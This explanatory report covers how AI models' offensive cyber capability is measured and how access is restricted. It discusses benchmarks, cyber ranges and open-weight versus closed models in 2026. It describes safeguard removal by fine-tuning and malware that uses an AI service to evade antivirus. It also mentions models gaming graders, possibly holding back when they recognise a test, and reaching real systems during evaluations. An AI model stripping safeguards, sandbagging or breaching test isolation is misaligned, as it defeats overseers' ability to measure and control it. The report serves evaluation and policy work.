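# Cyber-capable AI models and the platforms that host them: how dangerous capability is assessed and access restricted

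## Model weights, hosting platforms and what makes a model cyber-capable

Some AI models can find security flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. A developer that keeps such a model on its own computers can mostly keep this capability from people who would misuse it. Once the model has been published for download, nobody can fully prevent misuse, though developers, governments and the websites that distribute models can make it slower and harder. Much of the dispute is about how much these obstacles help, and what defenders lose when access gets tighter.

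### What the weights are

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out close to random. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of these pieces, the weights contain what the model has learned. The same file holds its ability to write French and its ability to spot a mistake in a program, so a developer cannot simply leave out the second when sharing the first.

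Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Both require hardware, and the largest models require a lot of it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, argue that the cost of this hardware concentrates the risk from the largest downloadable models among well-resourced actors. This is limited reassurance, because one such actor is enough. As they also point out, a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, and people with no special skill can then download it.

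### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Users send requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs, and get answers back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes several degrees of closure. Some closed models have no outside users. Others are available only through a single app. Still others accept requests from any customer's software, or let customers fine-tune them on the developer's machines without giving them the weights.

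An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, usually incorrectly. Anyone may read, change and share the source code of open-source software, such as the Linux kernel, and can rebuild the working program from it. A model has no exact equivalent of source code, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

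Few well-known models meet that standard. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested models against it, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, passed. Meta's Llama 2, Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because components were missing or the legal terms were incompatible. Ai2, which develops OLMo, still publishes its training data, evaluations and snapshots of the weights taken during training.

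These differences matter a great deal for research, but they probably matter less for cyber misuse than the argument over labels suggests. Someone who wants to break into a network needs a model they can run and adapt, and the weights are enough for both. The training data would mostly help them build another model, which is not their goal.

The most important distinction is between closed and open-weight models, and a developer that releases a model's weights cannot later recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because users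 download it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and their copies would still work if the company removed the file.

### What a hosting platform does

Hosting platforms make large models easier to share and find. They store the weights, data and code that users upload, keep a version history, show a page describing each model (the "model card"), and provide the files to anyone who requests them or only to people the uploader approves.

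The best-known hosting platform is Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download records from 2020 to 2025, calls it the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face now hosts over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million "Spaces", which are small applications for trying models in a browser.

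Alibaba's ModelScope is the main Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. The World Internet Conference says it has over 170,000 models, nearly 30,000 datasets and more than 25 million users. GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), whose title mistranslates the platform's Chinese name, attributes the same model and user counts to Alibaba Cloud, which dates them to about March 2026. It adds that ModelScope had only 70,000 models nine months earlier. On Hugging Face itself, most of the trending models created in 2025 came from China or were derived from a Chinese model, according to the company's *State of Open Source* report (2026).

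GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, also hosts some model files. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that GitHub had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025.

These totals are not comparable with one another, since a GitHub project may be a short script, and they do not measure danger. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to a narrow subset of open-weight models, those that approach or match the best available in the skills that matter for risk, to avoid burdening everyone else.

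Some platforms also run models for their visitors, as Hugging Face does with Spaces. A company that runs a model on its own machines can monitor requests and refuse some of them, but if it distributes the model's weights instead, it can decide only whether to share them and with whom.

### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an attack

Suppose a bakery's customers enter the number of loaves they want in an online order form, and the programmer never thought to rule out negative numbers. If someone orders two cakes and minus three loaves, the shop's computer takes the price of three loaves off the bill.

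The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness in a program that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. The order with the minus sign is an exploit, an input that takes advantage of the weakness. While the bakery doesn't know about the flaw, and so has no fix, the flaw is a zero-day, because the defender has had zero days to repair it. Some of the most serious flaws allow arbitrary code execution, which means an attacker can make the victim's computer run a program of the attacker's choosing. If the bakery's program had such a flaw, a customer could type a program into the box for delivery notes, such as one that copies the customer list, and the shop's computer would run it.

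A tester paid by the bakery and a cheat can find the missing check in the same way. Each goes through the form box by box, looking for input the programmer failed to expect, then types a minus sign and watches the total fall. Only the tester writes a report. If either of them asks an AI model whether the form handles negative numbers properly, nothing in the question shows which of them is asking. The model may help the cheat if it answers, but refusing would let the tester down.

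The bakery is an ordinary example of what people in the field call "dual use". Another is an AI system that competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran to improve the defence of real software. Attackers would want that system as much as defenders would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in the final it found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, along with others they had not planted.

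Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chain that begins with reconnaissance, in which attackers learn what systems a target runs and where it may be weak. They then build or obtain an exploit and use it to get in. Once inside, they try to keep their access while they work towards a goal such as stealing data or destroying systems.

A model can be good at one of these stages and poor at the next. "Cyber-capable" therefore covers two abilities. The first is skill at single technical tasks, above all finding flaws and writing the code that exploits them. The second is persistence, which means carrying a plan through many steps, keeping track of what has happened and recovering from mistakes. Models acquired the technical skill sooner. The report, written at the start of 2026, still found systems that issued irrelevant commands or lost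 their place in long sequences. Even so, one developer had reported in November 2025 that an attacker used its models for 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Developers protect their models with two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. System-level safeguards operate outside the model: classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, identity checks and account bans.

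| Safeguard | Kind | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous material from the training data | Model-level | Remains, and is among the hardest to reverse; unproven for cyber |
| Refusal training | Model-level | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | System-level | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans | System-level | Gone, unless another company runs the model and applies its own |
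| Repairing or withdrawing the model | System-level | Reaches only those who choose to update |

Malware shows the value of system-level control. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running and has the service write code to evade antivirus programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the provider can disable this malware by suspending the attacker's account. This doesn't work against an attacker who runs a model from downloaded weights, because no account is needed.

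Model-level safeguards come with the downloaded weights, but they may not last. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Safeguards on recent open-weight models barely interfered with AISI's own tests. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall a released model.

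Safeguards on an open-weight model still have some use. Although a screening program that any user can disable does little against a determined attacker, Tse and colleagues think it helps prevent accidents, deters unsophisticated attackers and gives honest companies something to build on.

### Four points of restriction

The four points for restricting a dangerous capability are training, the developer's service, the release of the weights and the hosting platform.

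A developer can try to prevent the capability from forming by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Tampering cannot restore a skill the model never learned, although a user can still supply some of the missing information later. In biology, filtering has successfully reduced what models know about dangerous topics. Casper and colleagues write that it is an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because offensive and defensive skills are so closely intertwined. For example, a model trained on enough code to write a secure order form for the bakery can probably also spot flaws in an insecure one. Some researchers are trying to train selected skills into separate modules that a developer could withhold at release, but Tse and colleagues report results only at small scale.

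Developers have the most precise control over a model when they keep its weights closed and offer it through their own service. They can decide who uses it and what those users may ask, and they can change these rules quickly. They can also run a trusted access scheme, which gives vetted users cyber functions that the public does not get. But an attacker who is refused access can go elsewhere, and can run a capable open-weight model offline, where no one else can monitor its use.

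A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. Because few safeguards remain after release, Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Options between publishing and withholding the weights include staged release, in which selected testers get the model before the weights are published. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* (2025) points out that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. Restraint by a single laboratory therefore mostly delays the release of such models.

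A hosting platform can put a model's files in a gated repository, where users must accept conditions or wait for approval before they download, and it can take files down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers but a weak one to motivated attackers, who can look for a copy elsewhere. Conditions of use also tend to get lost when somebody uploads a modified version. Still, once the developer can no longer control a model, the platforms and the companies that run downloaded models for customers have the main remaining means of restricting its use.

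### Main events of 2026

- April: Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview shows one of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed.
- June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model that AISI had tested by July.
- July: an intrusion hits Hugging Face.
- August: Z.ai sets out a staged release for GLM-5.3, with vetted security partners testing it before the weights come out.
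- September: OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra appears.

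## How offensive cyber capability is measured

Testers measure how well a model hacks by giving it a target and seeing how far it gets, because nobody can tell by inspecting its weights. Someone must first build the target, decide what counts as success and write a program that checks for it. In almost every such test, the model works as an agent. Software repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and shows it the results, until the model succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. Testers often set that budget in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

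Tests of offensive cyber capability differ mainly in how much of an attack they cover. Broader tests look more like the attacks people worry about, but they are harder to build in large numbers.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Security professionals train and compete on capture-the-flag tasks. The organiser hides a short string of text, called the flag, in a system with a weakness, and anyone who exploits the weakness can read the flag. In an exercise based on the bakery, the flag might be the name of an invented customer that the order form should never reveal. To test a model, evaluators give it access to the system and instructions to find the flag. Scoring takes no judgement, because the model either submits the right string or doesn't.

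AISI has 96 tests that it now calls narrow cyber tasks. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts them into four levels by who could usually solve them: a technical non-expert such as a data analyst, an apprentice with one to three years in cybersecurity, a practitioner with three to ten years, and an expert with more than ten. AISI uses 70 of the tasks to compare new models with old ones. It gives a model five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and reports the average success rate.

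Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, with a limit of 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, only 8 of the 70 comparison tasks are at the expert level, so a single task can move the expert average by more than 12 percentage points.

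The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, has its own set, CTF-Archive, with 285 difficult challenges from a training platform that Arizona State University developed. A model's score is the percentage of challenges it completes.

Every capture-the-flag task guarantees that there is a weakness to find and that the model is looking in the right place, but a real attacker can't assume either. AISI also points out that even the expert tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack may combine dozens of steps across many machines.

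### Known flaws in real software

Capture-the-flag tasks use weaknesses planted on purpose, whereas *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 flaws that programmers made by accident in 188 software projects. The model gets a program's source code and a written description of the flaw, and it has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2025, but that score is now out of date. The same work also found 34 previously unreported flaws and 18 incomplete repairs, which is more informative than the score because it shows that the ability being measured extends beyond the test.

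A model usually succeeds in CyberGym by making a program crash. Crashing a bakery's order form would lose the shop a few orders. Copying its customer list is much harder, because the attacker has to turn an uncontrolled failure into a controlled one, and a crash test does not measure that step. CyberGym also gives the model a description of the flaw, which an attacker looking for a zero-day would not have.

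*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 920 flaws from 139 projects. The model must find each flaw itself, produce an input that triggers it and write a repair. Because the last stage is a repair and not an exploit, the test measures defensive skill at least as much as offensive skill.

### ExploitBench: from a crash to control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) studies the difference between causing a crash and building a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Billions of devices use V8, and its developers have built protections around it. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws.

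The model gets V8's source code, copies of the vulnerable version, ordinary programming tools and the patch V8's developers wrote to fix the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one command, and can submit any number of attempts. A program checks each attempt for 16 capability flags, which are milestones on the way to a full exploit, unlike the hidden strings of a capture-the-flag task. Lee and Brumley group the flags into five tiers. For three of the nine models they tested, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

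| Stage | What the model must achieve | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5 | Make V8 run the faulty lines | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Tier 4 | Make the vulnerable version fail where the repaired one does not | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| Tier 3 | Control data inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Tier 2 | Locate, read or change data outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
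| Tier 1, first flag | Redirect the program to a chosen place | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Tier 1, second flag | Run code of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A test that stopped at Tier 4 would have scored GPT-5.5 at 27 and Mythos Preview at 37, a modest difference. At the top tier, GPT-5.5 scored 0 and Mythos Preview scored 18. None of the eight publicly available models reached that tier in the main experiment, although GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

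Lee and Brumley also guarded against cheating, because models sometimes find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the task. Their grader sets new random secrets for every submission and ignores anything the model claims without proof. An exploit counts only if it works in three randomised rounds.

ExploitBench scores depend on what is counted and how the test is run, so readers should check both before comparing scores from different documents. Pooling three runs shows whether a model can do something at all, not how often it will. On the flaws where Mythos Preview reached the top level, it typically did so in two runs out of three. CAISI calculates the score as a percentage of all available capability flags and gives Mythos Preview 57%. Lee and Brumley count complete exploits, and by that count the same model has 18 out of 41, or 44%. CAISI also ran its version with automatic reminders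 to keep working.

ExploitBench gives the model the patch, so it doesn't test whether the model could have found the flaw. The setup is still realistic, because attackers can study a published patch and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet.

### The Last Ones

In a cyber range, the model must carry out the stages of an attack in sequence. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected internal database and copy out the data, collecting passwords and taking over more machines along the way. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, which allow partial credit.

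Testers report the average number of steps a model completes on this range and the number of runs in which it reaches the end. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end, doing so in 3 of 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so AISI could conclude little about its skill with industrial systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. By July, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 runs, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi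 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

AISI can't tell why a model stopped from the number of steps alone. A model that stops at step 16 may have lacked the technical skill for step 17, or it may have lost track of its plan. AISI also treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its narrow tasks, because it has so few ranges. A model that happens to do well on one network could look more capable than it is, which is much less likely with 70 separate tasks.

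The Last Ones is also an easy target. AISI built a route through it, nobody defends it, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next ranges to be harder. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The builders planted no route through it, so a model can succeed only by finding one they left by accident. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI expected the range to remain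 difficult for some time.

Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

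An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that passing a test and building it are different tasks.

The way the models got in may matter more than their speed. In earlier ranges, AISI had seen models apply known techniques. In this one, both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments to test them and building their own tools.

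AISI misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The results therefore can't show that either model would have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The error affects the comparison between ranges less, because The Last Ones also starts the attacker inside the network. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing on Zero Energy, which suggests that the extra access alone was not enough. Twelve successes in twelve runs is also a firmer result than three in ten, though it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty.

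Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

### One scale for many tests

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to rank models that have not all taken the same tests. A pupil who solves problems that most others fail is probably able, and a problem that able pupils fail is probably hard. A statistician can therefore estimate the pupils' abilities and the problems' difficulties together from a table of who solved what.

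The appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

CAISI's charts use larger units, in which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. An equivalent formula in those units is:

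P = 1/(1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty)/400))

CAISI does not print the formula in this form, but it follows from the appendix, where the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal e^(θ − δ). The odds therefore grow tenfold when θ − δ increases by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Setting 2.3 units equal to 400 points gives the formula above, which uses the same curve as chess ratings.

If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. A model 200 points better has odds of about 3.2 to 1 (the square root of 10), or a 76% chance. The same lead adds fewer percentage points when the weaker model rarely succeeds. If the weaker model succeeds 1% of the time, one that is 400 points better succeeds only about 9% of the time.

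CAISI's cyber scale uses results from ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older benchmarks. CAISI can place a model on the scale without results from all four, but with less confidence. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they had only its ExploitBench results to place it on the scale, so they gave its position a wider margin of error.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's cyber ability. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well, but one number can hide large differences on individual benchmarks. In CAISI's own data, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have similar scores on ExploitBench (41% and 38%) but very different scores on CTF-Archive (71% and 48%). The scale is therefore better for following trends than for predicting how a particular model would perform against a particular target.

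### Why one success in ten can matter

An attacker who gets into only one network in ten may still be doing well, because failed attempts can be cheap. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850.

Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones in one of ten runs. If its true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent, ten more runs have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all failing, and so about a 65% chance of at least one success.

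This figure is rough, partly because it comes from only ten runs. One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. At the bottom of that range, ten more runs would have only a 2–3% chance of producing at least one success, while at the top they would almost certainly produce one.

Repeated attacks may also not be independent outside the laboratory. AISI can reset its range after each run, but a real company that notices a failed attack may block the next one. Whatever stopped the model the first time may also stop it again. A model that always beats one network in ten and never beats the other nine also averages 10%, but repeating its attack on a network where it failed would achieve nothing. That would protect a company singled out by an attacker, but it would do little to stop an attacker who was willing to rob any company and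 moved on to the next.

### What makes scores too high or too low

Range results probably overstate the threat to real companies because the ranges lack human defenders. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no team watches the network and responds, so the test can't show whether a model would escape notice or keep its access for long. The security company Irregular measures evasion separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This appears to conflict with AISI's results for the same model, most likely because the two organisations' targets differed in difficulty, starting access or both.

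Limits on effort work in the opposite direction. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead, because a limit on money penalises models with expensive providers and a limit on time penalises those with slow servers. A turn limit allows a fair comparison between models, but it doesn't measure the money and time an attacker would spend.

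A model may also stop long before it has done all it can. Drawing out the most it can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 ExploitBench tasks. The model scored 32.4% when it could stop by itself, 53.3% when it was prompted to continue, and 67.0% when the software around it was also improved. The maximum was 2,000 turns in all three cases. In earlier tests by Lee and Brumley, milder encouragement raised the number of flaws that GPT-5.5 took to Tier 3 from 13 to 22 but halved the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

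When AISI compared open-weight and closed models, it made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full capabilities, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The underestimate may be larger, given how much the test set-up changed MiMo's score, although Kang and colleagues' 21 tasks were the easier ones in the benchmark.

Safeguards complicate the same comparison. In its capability tests, CAISI removed the system-level safeguards from Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but left every model's model-level safeguards in place. The closed models' scores therefore exceed what an ordinary customer could get from them. An open-weight model's score may be too low, because users can remove its refusal training. AISI likewise tested the Astra models on Zero Energy without their cyber safeguards. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure a model's capability, but the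 results are a poor guide to what the public can do with it.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test or its answers. ExploitBench is at risk because its flaws and patches are public, and Lee and Brumley have published transcripts of the public models' runs on Hugging Face. According to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Familiarity with the older flaws could explain the gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder. In either case, once a model scores 100% on a test, the test can't show whether its successor is better.

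A model may recognise that it is being tested. It might then hold back, which would make the score too low, or attack more freely than it would elsewhere because nothing real seems to be at stake. Evaluators can't tell from the success rate which of these happened. Test environments are also not always isolated from real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet, which protects outsiders but denies the model information and tools that a real attacker would have.

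## How far downloadable models trail closed ones

Since AISI began testing cyber capability in 2023, the most capable models have always been closed. The leading open-weight models trail by some months. Evaluators usually measure this gap by finding the closed model whose results an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. For example, an open-weight model released in June that performs like a closed model released in February trails by four months.

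### A gap in months and a gap in scores

A gap in months gives the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has matched. An open-weight model that matches a year-old closed model is twelve months behind, whether closed models have improved a little or a lot in that year.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, shows that a downloadable model can be only months behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, in February. But closed models had improved sharply in April. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while the closed model Mythos Preview scored 57%.

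If closed models improve at a steady pace, a lag in months can be converted into a gap in ability. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Lyptus Research study that measured models by the length of the offensive cyber tasks they could handle, counted in the time a person would need. The best closed models of early 2026 could handle tasks of about three hours, and that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months, or one doubling, so they should have handled tasks of about an hour and a half. If the lag stayed the same, they would still handle tasks half as long after the next doubling, but the gap would have grown from an hour and a half to three hours.

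The count in months also covers only leads that open-weight models have already closed. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 general benchmarks, measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open-weight model does. That measure can't show how long the closed models' current lead will last, which is what a defender would most like to know.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

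In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on its cyber ranges and on the 70 narrow tasks it uses for comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released V4-Pro in April. The table shows which closed model each open-weight model resembled.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones (simulated company network) |
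|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Like Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Like Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarizes this as a gap of 4 to 7 months. V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones doesn't fit that range well, since Sonnet 4.5 outperformed it and was not among the best closed models for cyber even at release. The range therefore describes the best open-weight model better than it describes open-weight models in general.

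The narrow tasks provide firmer evidence because AISI has few ranges. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty. Both open-weight models still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks with a much larger token budget. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The drop to 4 to 7 months is the best evidence that the gap narrowed, because the same organisation made similar measurements both times. Still, the two ranges overlap, the newer one is based on two models, and AISI has not published the earlier tests in detail.

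CAISI arrived at the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, so neither Z.ai nor any other company offering the model could affect the results. GLM-5.2 came closer to closed models on capture-the-flag challenges than on building exploits. It completed 39% of CTF-Archive challenges and scored 21% on ExploitBench, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 48% and scored 38%.

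CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by less in cyber than in general capability, where it resembled GPT-5.2, a model six months older. On standard benchmarks, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's own private software engineering test, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A developer's own results on public tests can make the gap look smaller than it is, which matters for GLM-5.2's successor.

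### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights came out. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

K3's 32% score came entirely from partial progress, such as making the browser engine fail in a way useful to an attacker. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

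K3 did better at attacking a network. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so in April. But K3 was much less reliable than the best closed model, which by July completed the attack in seven runs out of ten.

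Irregular, a security company, found a similar pattern with its own attack scenarios. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks, including three it solved that required several steps of exploitation. It solved none of the longer scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. According to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested that completed one of these scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to complete scenarios in early 2026.

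K3 produced no verified success in Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real software. Irregular thinks open-weight models now lack reliability over long operations more than security knowledge. This fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed by more on ranges than on narrow tasks. AISI used only a few ranges, so Irregular's results from different tests make the explanation more convincing.

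### Five evaluations of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and published the weights later that month. Five organisations, including Z.ai, have since reported on its offensive cyber capability.

Z.ai's own results for its new model were high. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws in real software, higher than Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to the business news site KrASIA. Z.ai considered the new model stronger at finding flaws than at the deeper stages of exploiting them.

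Both versions use the same base model, which is the model after its long general training. Z.ai produced the improvement by having the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Developers can apparently gain a great deal of offensive capability this way without building a larger model, so a gap that reflects differences in computing power could still close quickly in cyber.

CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a US estimate that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American models by around four months. That is about the same lag as GLM-5.2's, even though closed models had advanced sharply in between.

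In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. They report that GLM-5.3 built 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview built 56. If the two models had equal ability and the attempts were independent, a difference at least this large would appear about half the time, so the result gives no reason to think that Mythos Preview was better at this task.

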